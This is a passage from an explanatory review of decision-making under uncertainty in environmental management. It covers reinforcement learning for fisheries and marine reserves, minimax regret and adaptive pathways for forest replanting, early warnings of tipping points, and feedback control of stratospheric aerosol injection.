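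In their second test, an ecosystem slowly deteriorates toward a tipping point, and managers can pay to slow or reverse the damage. The RL policy spent heavily near the tipping point, while a fixed policy spent just enough to stop further deterioration. Under the fixed policy, random variation pushed most of the simulated ecosystems past the tipping point. Under the RL policy, few crossed it, and most of those recovered. But the RL policy cost more at first and did not overtake the fixed one until about year 200. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, rewards that distant would count for almost nothing. Unlike real managers, the program could also cross the tipping point repeatedly in training and learn where it was.

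In 2023 Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested RL on harder problems. With one species, RL matched the best classical rule. With three species, only one of them fished, all the methods did about equally well. RL did best when boats fished two of the three, including when one species bred more and more slowly, as it might under climate change. The simulation always gave the manager the exact size of each population.

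The reward in these tests also penalized late collapses only lightly. If a species nearly died out in year $t$, the run ended and the program lost $100/t$ points, as well as any later catches. That is 10 points in year 10 and 1 point in year 100. This penalty may suit a fishery where early collapse is the main worry, but it is wrong for harm that builds up slowly.

### Walleye in Alberta

The best comparison of RL with ordinary fishing rules concerns walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under a special licence in about 30 Alberta lakes. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) simulates a walleye population with 20 age groups. In most years a modest number of young fish join the population, but each year there is a 2.5% chance that 10 to 30 times the usual number will join. The manager sees only survey results,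 which have errors of about 10%.

The researchers compared five policies:

- a constant rate, which takes the same share of the stock every year;
- a default precautionary rule following Canadian government guidance, which bans fishing below one stock size, allows the full rate above another, and slides between them;
- a tuned precautionary rule of the same shape, with its three numbers chosen by a computer search;
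- an RL policy that sees the weight of the stock;
- an RL policy that also sees the average weight of a fish.

They trained or tuned each policy for three goals: the largest total catch, steady catches, and a catch of large "trophy" fish, which counts only fish older than ten. Training an RL policy took six million simulated years, which ran in a bit under two hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average scores over 500 runs of 1,000 years each, without discounting. Scores are comparable only within a column.

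| Policy | Total catch | Steady catches | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| RL, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| RL, stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Reinforcement learning did no better than tuned simple rules at increasing total catch or keeping catches steady. Tuning mattered more than the kind of policy, since tuning the precautionary rule increased the catch by about 11% over the default version.

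For trophy fish, the RL policy with both observations beat the next-best policy by about 30%. After an unusually large generation of young fish lowered the average weight, the policy stopped fishing. When that generation was 10 to 15 years old, the policy allowed a burst of heavy fishing, which in one case took about three-quarters of the vulnerable fish. RL can thus find a policy that forgoes catches for years for a larger reward later.

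RL may not explain all of the improvement. The RL policy without the average weight scored slightly below the constant rate, so the extra observation was essential. Nobody tested a simple rule that used average weight, such as "fish only when the average weight is above a set level". The computer search also seems to have missed some good settings for the precautionary rule. A constant rate is a precautionary rule with both stock thresholds at zero, so a thorough search should have found a rule that scored at least as well as the constant rate on trophy fish.

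The walleye simulator has no tipping point either. In its breeding equation, each spawning fish produces more surviving young as the stock shrinks, so the population tends to recover. A policy that sometimes takes three-quarters of the vulnerable fish might be disastrous in a lake where a small population can't recover, and nothing in the training would have discouraged it.

RL can also do worse than a very simple method. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026), an RL program rearranged land uses on a map to increase the benefits people get from nature. It achieved only about 66% of the gain from a "greedy" rule that always makes the single change that looks best. The researchers suspect that the causes were incomplete training, too little exploration of some 2,500 possible actions, and missing information about protected land. Reports of RL results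 should include a greedy rule and a well-tuned simple policy for comparison.

### Planning marine reserves with CAPTAIN

CAPTAIN is a reinforcement learning system that chooses which areas to protect, and in what order, as the climate changes. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) tested new ways of training it on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. The program could protect 17,000 map cells in all.

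The original version protected 1,000 cells at a time. Its training method, evolution strategies, makes random changes to copies of the network, runs each copy through a whole plan, and shifts the network toward the copies that scored well. The researchers replaced this method with PPO, which they limited to 50 cells at a time because larger batches made training unstable. They then retrained the network using evolution strategies with batches of 50, to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of smaller batches.

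| Training method | Cells per step | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Evolution strategies | 50 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO | 50 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO, predicting the full range of results | 50 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, trained on the worst quarter | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

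The numbers are counts of species in each risk category at the end of the simulation. When the old method was retrained with steps of 50 cells, it also left no species Endangered, and it cut the number of Vulnerable species from 18 to 6. Most of the gain therefore came from the smaller steps rather than from the new algorithm, PPO. PPO's main advantage was its shorter training time, about 19 hours instead of 58.

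Each row comes from a single training run, and RL results can vary between runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. A simulator can also easily run 340 small steps, but a government is unlikely to create marine reserves in 340 rounds. Planners should check whether the benefit remains when they combine the steps into a few large decisions.

The last row of the table is a test of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst share of outcomes, here the worst quarter. This measure matters for irreversible harm because a policy with the best average result may still be terrible in a few futures. Suppose one plan saves 10, 10, 10 or 0 species in four equally likely futures, and another always saves 7. The first has the better average, 7.5 against 7, but its CVaR is 0 and the second plan's is 7, so a planner who wants to avoid disasters would choose the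 second.

To train for this, Quintero Ossa and colleagues used only the worst quarter of simulated runs. They report no improvement, but their table shows fewer Near Threatened and Vulnerable species and two more Endangered ones. This version also trained on twice as many runs per update. These results are not good evidence for or against the method.

The simulator could not test the method fairly, because none of its simulated futures turned out worse than the others. The researchers tested each finished policy under ten random patterns of disturbance, meant to represent events like marine heatwaves, and the species counts were identical every time. The disturbances were too mild to move any species into a different category, and every run used the same climate scenario. The "worst" training runs were probably just those in which the program's own random choices turned out badly.

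A planner can check for this problem before training by running one fixed policy through many simulated futures. If the results hardly differ, training on the worst ones is pointless, and the remedy is to simulate a wider range of futures. *BoreaRL* (2025), a simulator of northern forests in which the program takes one action a year, generates a new random climate for every run. But CVaR still accounts only for disasters that the simulator can produce, and it depends on the simulator's probabilities for them.

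### When better forecasts lead to worse decisions

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that a planner that trains in the simulator that predicts best can end up with a poor policy, even if the forecasts were made before the data came in.

In the first example, a manager wants to conserve cormorants and sustain catches of striped bass and herring. The manager can count the cormorants and bass, but not the herring that both eat. Model A predicts the counts accurately, and model B predicts them badly. The manager uses one of the models to choose a fixed level of fishing. Choosing with model B gives a result almost as good as possible, while choosing with model A gives one only 38% as good.

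A second example is a fishery with a single stock and no discounting. The best policy keeps the stock at the size where it grows fastest, so a model only needs to get that size right. A model that doubles the true growth at every stock size forecasts very badly, but the policy computed from it is still the best one because its growth peaks at the right size. Another model can follow the true growth curve closely and forecast well, yet lead to overfishing because it puts the peak at too small a stock.

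The manager gets no warning, because the model that forecasts better predicts a small stock and poor catches, and following its advice then produces them. Each accurate prediction makes the manager more confident that nothing better is possible.

Adaptive management can have the same problem, since it gives more weight to models that predict well. Boettiger simulated a manager who began 99% sure of the model that produced the better policy. After one year of data, the manager was almost certain of the other model. Learning reduced the long-run value of the catch by 58% when there were two candidate models and by 32% when there were 42.

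These figures show that the trap is possible, but not that it is common. The comparison favors the manager who doesn't learn, because that manager starts out almost certain of the model that happens to lead to the best decisions. Real managers don't know which model that is. Learning would also have worked if the true model had been on the list.

One option is to consider a wider range of models. Another is to try an action that none of the current models recommends, such as lowering a fishery's quotas for a few years to see how the stock behaves at a larger size. That experiment is fairly safe because managers can raise the quotas again. Testing how the stock behaves at a smaller size is much riskier.

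### When the simulator lacks the threshold

Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, tested what happens when planners don't know about a tipping point. They simulated a fish stock that settles at around 8 units but dies out if it falls below 5, then fitted several models to 40 years of data recorded while the stock was healthy.

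All of the models fitted well because they are nearly identical near the healthy level. A model with no tipping point scored clearly better on two standard measures for choosing between models, because it was simpler, and the models scored almost the same on a third. The researchers computed the best policy for the simpler model and applied it to 100 simulated fisheries. The policy consistently pushed the stock past the tipping point.

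Discounting makes such an error more dangerous. Suppose the example fishery from the start of this section has a tipping point at a stock of 4, and the simulator leaves it out. The policy for a discount factor of 0.99 keeps the stock near 4.9, so the mistake may never show. The policy for 0.9 lowers the stock toward 3.6, crossing the tipping point and destroying the stock, even though no collapse occurred in the simulator.

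Better monitoring of a healthy stock would do little to locate its tipping point. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) analyses a manager who draws down a stock with a tipping point at an unknown level. The manager learns more about where the tipping point is only by drawing the stock below its past minimum, which risks crossing it.

Boettiger and colleagues found that a policy computed from a different kind of model, a Gaussian process, avoided the crashes. A Gaussian process is a flexible statistical curve that follows the data closely where there are data and becomes very uncertain elsewhere. The policy kept the stock at sizes that managers had already observed and earned nearly as much as a policy based on the true model.

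Some of that caution came from the researchers' assumptions rather than the data. Far from any observations, a Gaussian process's predictions return to the average its users assumed at the start. The researchers assumed an average of zero, so the model's predictions were pessimistic for stock sizes nobody had observed. Assuming zero was sensible for a fishery that might collapse, but an optimistic assumption could have encouraged more fishing.

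Simulators can also be wrong about whether an intervention will help or harm a species, not just about thresholds. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, used data from 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five species of single-celled organisms counted daily for 19 days. For each ecosystem, they found 500 versions of a standard model that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated an intervention that reduced one species and asked whether each species would end up better or worse off. For 91% of the simulated interventions, fewer than 85% of the versions agreed on the answer.

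These models were fitted to the counts alone, with no information about which species ate or competed with which. Managers usually know more than that. On Macquarie Island, for example, they already knew that cats ate rabbits. The researchers respond that models built on known relationships also tend to give ambiguous predictions, and that real ecosystems are far more complicated than a jar. A planner who trains RL on just one of 500 equally good models is making an arbitrary choice that won't be visible in the resulting policy.

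### Does "model-free" learning avoid the problem?

Many RL methods, including PPO, are "model-free", meaning that they learn which actions tend to bring rewards without predicting the ecosystem's next state. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that this lets managers bypass the search for a best model. Scientists often can't tell which ecological model is right, so this would be a great advantage if it were true of the whole process.

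In the fishery studies, the reinforcement learning (RL) program practised on a simulator, which is a model that someone wrote and fitted to data, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. Scientists use data to estimate a model and then use the model to produce a policy, whether they choose RL or a classical method. The term "model-free" describes only the learning algorithm. If the simulator has no tipping point, an RL program can't learn to avoid one, and a penalty for harmful side effects won't help if the simulator never produces them.

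The 2023 paper's robustness test changed the simulator's numbers at random, and RL still beat a classical rule. But the researchers retrained the RL policy for every new set of numbers, so the test shows only that the method works in a range of simulated fisheries. A manager with an inaccurate simulator needs to know whether a policy trained in one fishery would work in another, which the test didn't measure. Chapman and colleagues themselves warn that policies trained in a single simulator seldom work well after even small changes.

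Some programs learn from historical records instead of a simulator, so they can only learn about actions that managers took. Records of a healthy fish stock contain no information about a threshold it never crossed. Northern cod has only one recorded collapse, and its causes are disputed, so a program can learn very little from it.

A rule of thumb can also work without a model. Boettiger gives the example of raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly when it has not. This works for many kinds of stock if the count responds quickly. But it can ruin a stock when there is a long feedback delay and a hidden tipping point, as the steady 10% increases did in the earlier hypothetical fishery.

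RL can handle much more complicated simulators than dynamic programming can, so planners no longer have to leave out age groups, other species or a changing climate just to make the problem solvable. The extra detail helps if it is accurate, but the laboratory ecosystems show how hard it is to model even five species in a jar accurately.

RL can also train one policy on many simulators, including some with tipping points at different levels. Training then favours policies that avoid stock sizes at which the stock collapses in any of the simulators. This is the most promising answer to model error in this work, although Montealegre-Mora and colleagues left it for future research in 2023 because it needs much more computing. Someone still has to decide which simulators to include and how often to train on each, and those choices in effect assign probabilities to the simulators.

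## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Often nobody knows how much weight each simulator or forecast should get. Some methods let managers choose an option without first settling those weights. Most of these methods either compare how badly each option could turn out or leave part of the decision for later.

### Replanting a burnt forest

In a hypothetical example, a forester has to replant a burnt hillside with local trees, drought-tolerant trees or a mix of the two. The trees should stand for a century, and climate models differ on whether the region will become wetter or drier. The forester scores each option in three futures, then averages each option's scores twice, using a different set of probabilities each time.

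| | Wet | Moderate | Dry | Average if the chances are 50%, 30%, 20% | Average if they are 40%, 30%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local trees | 10 | 6 | 0 | **6.8** | 5.8 |
| Drought-tolerant trees | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Mix | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.3 | **6.1** |

Local trees have the best average under the first set of probabilities. Moving ten percentage points from wet to dry puts the mix ahead, and climate science can rarely estimate probabilities that precisely.

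The forester can compare regrets instead. Regret is the gap between what an action yields in a given future and what the best action for that future would have yielded. In the dry future, for example, local trees yield 0 and drought-tolerant trees yield 8, so planting local trees has a regret of 8.

| | Wet | Moderate | Dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local trees | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Drought-tolerant trees | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
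| Mix | 3 | 0 | 3 | **3** |

The minimax regret rule needs no probabilities and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the mix. If the first set of probabilities was right after all, the forester gives up 0.5 points, or about 7% of the best average, for protection against a much bigger mistake.

A simpler rule picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Here it also picks the mix, whose worst payoff is 5, but a future where the choice hardly matters can change the result. Suppose the forester adds a future in which a firestorm destroys nearly everything, with payoffs of 0 for local trees, 1 for drought-tolerant trees and 0 for the mix. The rule now picks drought-tolerant trees because of that one-point difference, while minimax regret still picks the mix.

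### Finding out when a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a broader method in 2003 called robust decision making. It starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast:

1. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying everything they are unsure about.
2. Software searches for the conditions that the bad results have in common.
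3. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
4. Managers compare the surviving plans and decide which weaknesses they can accept.

The forest example is small enough to do this by hand. Local trees beat the mix by 3 in the wet future and lose to it by 5 in the dry one, so they have the better average only if

$$3\,p_{\text{wet}} > 5\,p_{\text{dry}}.$$

Local trees are therefore best if the wet future is more than 1.67 times as likely as the dry one. Drought-tolerant trees are best if the wet future is less than 0.75 times as likely, and the mix is best in between. The chance of the moderate future does not affect the ranking. Experts who cannot agree on three probabilities may still be able to agree on whether the wet future is more than 1.67 times as likely as the dry one.

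People may also disagree about the payoffs. In *Reflections on Environmental Decision Making*, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich describes a project on whether to let lightning fires burn, a decision that affects homeowners, timber companies and politicians. Dietterich concludes that such groups may find it easier to agree on a policy than on a reward function. The project's software simulates a user's proposed policy 1,000 times and shows the spread of results for whatever the user cares about. A homeowner and a timber company can then accept the same policy for different reasons.

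### Adaptive pathways

If part of the decision can wait, the forester doesn't have to prepare for every future at once. An adaptive pathway is a sequence of actions with agreed conditions for moving from one to the next. The forester might replant with local trees now, store drought-tolerant seed, and change species if the summers become dry enough. The stored seed has quasi-option value because the forester will learn more about the climate before the next planting.

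The plan needs a signpost to monitor and a trigger, the value at which managers act. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, set the trigger by counting back from the point at which the current action will stop meeting its goal. They call that point an "adaptation tipping point", but "threshold" is less confusing because nothing has to shift on its own when managers reach it.

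Suppose young local trees stop surviving once the summer water deficit is 60 millimetres above today's level. If the deficit grows by 2 millimetres a year, the threshold is 30 years off. The response takes 25 years:

| Step | Years needed | Finished by year |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit crosses the warning level | – | 5 |
| Detect the change | 5 | 10 |
| Decide | 3 | 13 |
| Build a nursery, raise seedlings and plant | 7 | 20 |
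| New trees establish themselves | 10 | 30 |

The deficit must therefore cross the warning level by year 5, when it is only 10 millimetres above today's. In general,

$$\text{warning level} = \text{threshold} - \text{yearly change} \times \text{lead time}.$$

If the deficit grows by 3 millimetres a year, the warning level is 60 − 75 = −15 millimetres. The forester should have started five years ago and shouldn't wait for a signal. Managers who don't know the rate should use the fastest they find plausible. They can also shorten the lead time. If getting permits and raising seedlings in advance cut the decision to one year and the planting to three, the warning level would be 60 − 57 = 3 millimetres, and the forester would have about a year before having to start.

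Weather makes such a small change hard to detect. Suppose the deficit typically varies by 40 millimetres from year to year, and the forester acts if the five-summer average is more than 10 millimetres above today's level. With no trend, the forester would still act about 29% of the time. With the real trend of 2 millimetres a year, the forester would miss it in years 6 to 10 about 37% of the time. Averaging ten weather stations would cut these error rates to about 4% and 14% if their weather were independent, but the weather at neighbouring stations rarely is.

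Haasnoot and colleagues faced this problem in the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flooding and freshwater supply. Extreme floods and droughts cause the damage, but they are too rare to reveal a trend in time. The team therefore recommends also monitoring averages, and combining records from ten rivers in north-western Europe. In simulations of strong warming, half of the runs showed a statistically clear trend in the summer rainfall deficit by roughly 2025 to 2035. A trend in the rivers' average summer flow took about ten years longer to appear.

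The evidence needed also depends on the action. A weak signal, with up to a 25% chance of arising without any real trend, may be enough to justify research or preparation. A large investment usually requires that chance to be below 5%. But flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to build, so managers may have to start building when the signal is weak, or before there is one.

It is less certain that agencies will act when a signal arrives. When the Delta Programme's experts warned that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme commissioned more research but did not bring its measures forward. That may have been the right response to an early warning. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers and concluded that the approach is moving from theory into practice. However, *Dynamic adaptive pathways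 planning for adaptation* (2025), which looks back on ten years of use in New Zealand, still describes concrete early action on climate change as elusive. A trigger has no effect unless someone has the money and authority to act on it, and agencies can arrange both in advance.

### Can statistics warn of an unknown tipping point?

The forester knew the threshold. For a lake or a fish stock, often nobody does, so ecologists have looked for warning signs in the data. The main idea is that a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it approaches a tipping point. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the normal state in year $t$, and $a$ the share of a disturbance that remains a year later:

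$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{1-a^2}.$$

As recovery slows, $a$ rises towards 1, so successive measurements become more alike and the swings get larger. If $a$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

The best evidence that managers can use warning signs comes from a lake experiment that Michael Pace, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published in 2017. They gradually fertilised a lake and stopped when the warning signs crossed limits they had set beforehand. The algae soon fell to about the level in an unfertilised lake, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. But the researchers had frequent sensor readings and could stop adding fertiliser at once.

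Managers of slow systems have neither advantage. With 20 annual surveys and a true $a$ of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A warning must also leave enough time to respond. In a 2009 model of a lake fishery, Reinette Biggs, Carpenter and William Brock found that managers who saw a warning could still avert a collapse by cutting fishing quickly, but not by restoring shoreline habitat, which takes decades.

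Some of the historical evidence for warning signs of a tipping point is also weaker than it looks, because it comes only from studying past collapses. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point, then selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. These often showed the supposed warning signs.

AI cannot yet reliably predict abrupt environmental changes. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated tipping points, and it beat the standard early-warning indicators in their tests. But in 2023, when Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tried a range of methods on plankton records from lakes, most indicators did no better than chance and the machine-learning model did poorly. Few of the abrupt changes in those lakes were tipping points of the kind the theory assumes.

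A warning sign is therefore a good reason to investigate or ease the pressure, especially if easing it is cheap, but the absence of warning signs is not a good reason to raise a cod quota.

### Planning with several models at once

Software can also include disagreement between experts in the decision problem. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) did this in *MOMDPs* for the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird in northern Australia. They asked four experts how a population would respond to four choices: doing nothing, managing fire and grazing, controlling feral cats, or providing nest boxes. Each expert's answers became a separate Markov decision process. The program treats which model is correct as a hidden part of the state, starts with equal weight on each expert, and updates the weights every year.

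In one simulation the third expert was right, and nest boxes were the best choice. The program at first gave more weight to the second expert, because controlling cats worked well under both experts' models, and it took several years to give more weight to the third. When the first or fourth expert was right, the program could not easily distinguish between them, but this did little harm because both recommended managing fire and grazing.

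The equal starting weights are still probabilities that someone chose. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, remove them. They look for the policy $\pi$ with the best result under whichever model $i$ is least favourable to it:

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi),$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward if model $i$ is true. Their example is also an endangered bird, which managers can only count as "high" or "low". One expert thinks that controlling cats gives a small population a 40% chance of growing, and another thinks 80%. A third agrees with the first about cats but disagrees about how often surveyors mistake a medium population for a large one. The policy can still learn, because each action depends on all the earlier counts.

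The best policy of this kind sometimes involves a random choice. If the forester picked the mix with probability 5/7 and drought-tolerant trees with probability 2/7, the average payoff would be at least 5.86 in every future, compared with 5 for the mix alone. A forester with many similar hillsides can get the same average by planting them in those proportions. With one hillside and one irreversible choice, the forester gets only one of the two outcomes, so the better average is less reassuring.

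The calculation soon becomes slow as the problem grows. Bovy and colleagues' calculation took 34 minutes with three population levels, three actions and three experts who disagreed about both the birds and the surveys. None of their larger versions finished within an hour. In a robot-navigation test, planning for four models together took 65 times as long as solving them separately. Bovy and colleagues also warn that the experts must score outcomes on the same scale, or the expert who uses the largest numbers can bias the policy.

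### Telling models apart before time runs out

Learning which expert is right may use up the money or time needed for a rescue. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. It can spend 6% finding out whether the air contains methane or smoke, or 6% opening ventilation doors, which makes the same exit safe in either case. It doesn't have enough charge to do both and still reach the surface.

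They argue that an action can make the disagreement irrelevant without resolving it. Catching the last Christmas Island pipistrelles would have done this for a while, since keepers could have protected the bats without knowing what was killing them in the wild.

Guo and Wang also prove how much evidence such an action can save. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure, and $g$ the chance of reaching a state where one plan suits both models. Using natural logarithms, the average evidence needed to tell the models apart is at least

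$$(1-\delta-g)\ln\frac{1-\delta-g}{\delta} + (\delta+g)\ln\frac{\delta+g}{1-\delta},$$

and zero once $g$ reaches $1-2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and no such state available, this is 1.76. In the earlier dam example, each spawning season supplied about 0.081, so the operator would need at least 22 seasons on average. If the operator had a 40% chance of reaching a state where one flow suited both models, the minimum would fall to about six.

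Guo and Wang tested a planner based on this idea on simulated computer outages and robots with hidden damage. The planner considers only plans with an estimated failure risk of at most 10% under every model it has not ruled out, then picks the one with the best worst-case chance of success. Standard worst-case planners also stayed within the limit but succeeded less often. When resources could suddenly drop, planners that focused on diagnosis failed in 25–40% of cases under their worst model. The new planner lost its advantage when the researchers removed the actions that made one plan suit several models and substituted equally expensive ones that didn't. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit in an ecosystem, where managers may not know which actions would suit every model.

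### Limits on the chance of disaster

Guo and Wang's 10% limit is an example of a chance constraint, a cap on the probability of an outcome that managers want to avoid. Dietterich came to the idea through work on tamarisk, an invasive shrub that spreads along rivers in the American West. It is fairly easy to estimate the cost of removing tamarisk, but not the dollar value of a native species. Dietterich therefore suggests leaving the species out of the reward and solving

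$$\text{minimise expected cost, subject to } P(\text{extinction within 100 years}) \leq 0.01.$$

Unlike a discounted penalty, this limit counts an extinction in year 90 as much as one in year 2. It doesn't count an extinction in year 101, so managers have to choose the period carefully.

The limit still puts an implicit price on the species. If relaxing it from 1% to 2% would save $2 million and managers refuse, they are valuing the species at $200 million or more. They should consider that figure, because the same money might save several other species. Sometimes no plan meets the limit, as was probably true for the pipistrelle by 2009. The program then needs a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the lowest risk.

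The larger problem is that the 1% comes from a model, and no monitoring programme could directly check a risk that small, about 1 in 10,000 a year. Averaging over models can also hide a serious warning. If three experts put the risk at 0.1% and a fourth puts it at 3%, the average is about 0.8% and the plan passes the 1% limit. The plan would fail if the limit were applied to each expert's model separately. The separate test is safer when the loss is irreversible, provided that the fourth expert's model is credible.

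### Who chooses the futures?

The main objection to robust methods is that they replace disputable probabilities with a list of scenarios that is also open to dispute. Suppose the forester adds a severe drought in which the local trees die and fuel a fire that destroys the mix too. The payoffs are 0 for local trees, 8 for drought-tolerant trees and 0 for the mix. The mix's largest regret is now 8, so minimax regret switches to drought-tolerant trees, whose largest regret is still 7. It would switch even if the severe drought had a one-in-a-million chance.

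Adding an option can have the same effect. If the original list included an irrigated plantation that yields 14 in the dry future and nothing otherwise, the largest regret would be 9 for the mix, 10 for the plantation and 7 for drought-tolerant trees. The plantation would change the choice between the other options even though the forester wouldn't choose it. Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this by adding an extreme future or an unrealistic option.

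Robust methods can also be too cautious. A manager who guards against every listed disaster may reject a good plan because it fails under one far-fetched model. Doing nothing may also fail under some models.

Defenders of robust decision making can reply that ordinary averages also depend on the list, since an unlisted future gets a probability of zero. Robust decision making at least shows which future changed the answer, so people can argue about that one. If the wet, moderate and dry futures keep their relative chances of 40:30:30, the mix still has a better average than drought-tolerant trees unless the chance of severe drought exceeds about 8%. Experts may be able to say whether 8% is plausible even if they can't give an exact probability.

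This reply is convincing when managers use the methods to find weaknesses in a plan, but much less convincing when they let minimax regret choose the plan. Average results are still a sensible guide for decisions that managers repeat and can correct, such as duck quotas. The case for accepting a lower average result to avoid the worst one is strongest when managers have only one chance.

The list should also cover a long enough period. Magnani, Baudena and colleagues, in *Reconciling short- and long-term predictions for ecosystem management*, recommend setting the period by the slowest process that matters. Eucalyptus trees can live for more than 200 years, but predictions about planting them around the Mediterranean generally stop within a century.

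No algorithm can guarantee that the candidate models include a correct one. Chadès and colleagues called this an unsolved challenge in 2012, and newer planning algorithms also start from a set of models that someone supplies. The forester can still prepare for surprises by leaving part of the hillside unplanted for a few years and storing seed from more species than the plan requires.

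## Steering a climate intervention: the case of stratospheric aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying tiny reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in a similar way. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C over the following year or so. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, estimate that reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would offset the heat trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added since 1850.

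Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but the particles fall out within a few years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. The right amount would also change as emissions rise or fall, volcanoes erupt, and scientists learn how strongly the climate responds. The amount would have to be set again every year, like a fishing quota, but for the whole planet.

### The feedback loop

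Most climate-model studies of SAI adjust the injections with a feedback controller, a formula that works a little like a thermostat. In one widely used set of simulations, which *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026) describes, the loop runs once a year:

1. Measure three things: the average global temperature, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.
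2. Compare each with its value in 2020.
3. Set the injections at 30°N, 15°N, 15°S and 30°S to correct the errors.
4. Run the climate model for another year and repeat.

If the north becomes too warm compared with the south, for example, the controller injects more in the north. The balance between them matters because it affects where tropical rain falls. Waxman and colleagues cite an estimate that an imbalance of 0.2 watts per square metre between the hemispheres would shift the tropical rain belt by about 0.2 degrees of latitude (some 20 kilometres).

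For a single target, the yearly injection $q_t$ is

$$q_t = m_t + k_P\,e_t + k_I \sum_{s \leq t} e_s,$$

where $m_t$ is the amount a model recommends in advance, $e_t$ is the measured temperature minus the target, and $k_P$ and $k_I$ set how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the model says that 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year will cool the world by 1°C, but the true figure is 0.8°C. The world stays too warm, so the sum of past errors grows and the injections grow with it. They settle at 15 million tonnes, which gives the full degree, although nobody has corrected the model. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, argues that this tolerance of model error makes feedback better than a schedule computed in advance.

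But a feedback controller corrects only the errors it measures. *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers of this kind hold regional temperatures reasonably steady in models but do worse with rainfall, and that nobody has used one to pursue more than three climate goals at once. The controller also can't react strongly to a single warm year. Global temperature typically varies by about 0.12°C from year to year in one leading climate model, several times the yearly warming from greenhouse gases.

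### Fast particles and slow evidence

| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere starts to respond to a change in sunlight | Weeks |
| Particles fall to 37% of their level after injections stop | 1 year |
| Particles have almost gone | 5 years |
| Upper ocean completes 63% of its response | 4–6 years |
| Scientists can tell whether anyone is injecting | 5–10 years |
| Scientists can tell which coordinated strategy is in use | 8–14 years |

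Waxman and colleagues propose the particle figures as requirements for any system. The ocean figure comes from *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (Soldatenko and Yusupov, 2017), which treats the upper ocean as a layer 75 metres deep. Dividing the layer's heat capacity by the extra heat the Earth loses per degree of warming gives a response time of 3.8 years. The paper assumes that climate feedbacks amplify warming by half, which lengthens the upper ocean's response time to 5.7 years, while the deep ocean takes centuries to respond.

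The last row comes from *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026). They used simulations of five strategies that inject aerosols at different latitudes, all starting in 2035 and aiming for the same global temperature. They trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the strategy from one year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice, then tested it on simulations not used in training. The classifier became reliable in 2043 with global and regional data together, and in 2049 with global data alone. At its best, it identified 13 of 15 test cases correctly.

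Global temperature was almost useless for telling the controllers apart, because every controller held it at the same level. No single regional measurement worked nearly as well as the combined data. The dates are uncertain. Changing one technical setting moved the 2043 result to anywhere from 2039 to 2049, and all the simulations came from one climate model, with only three runs per strategy.

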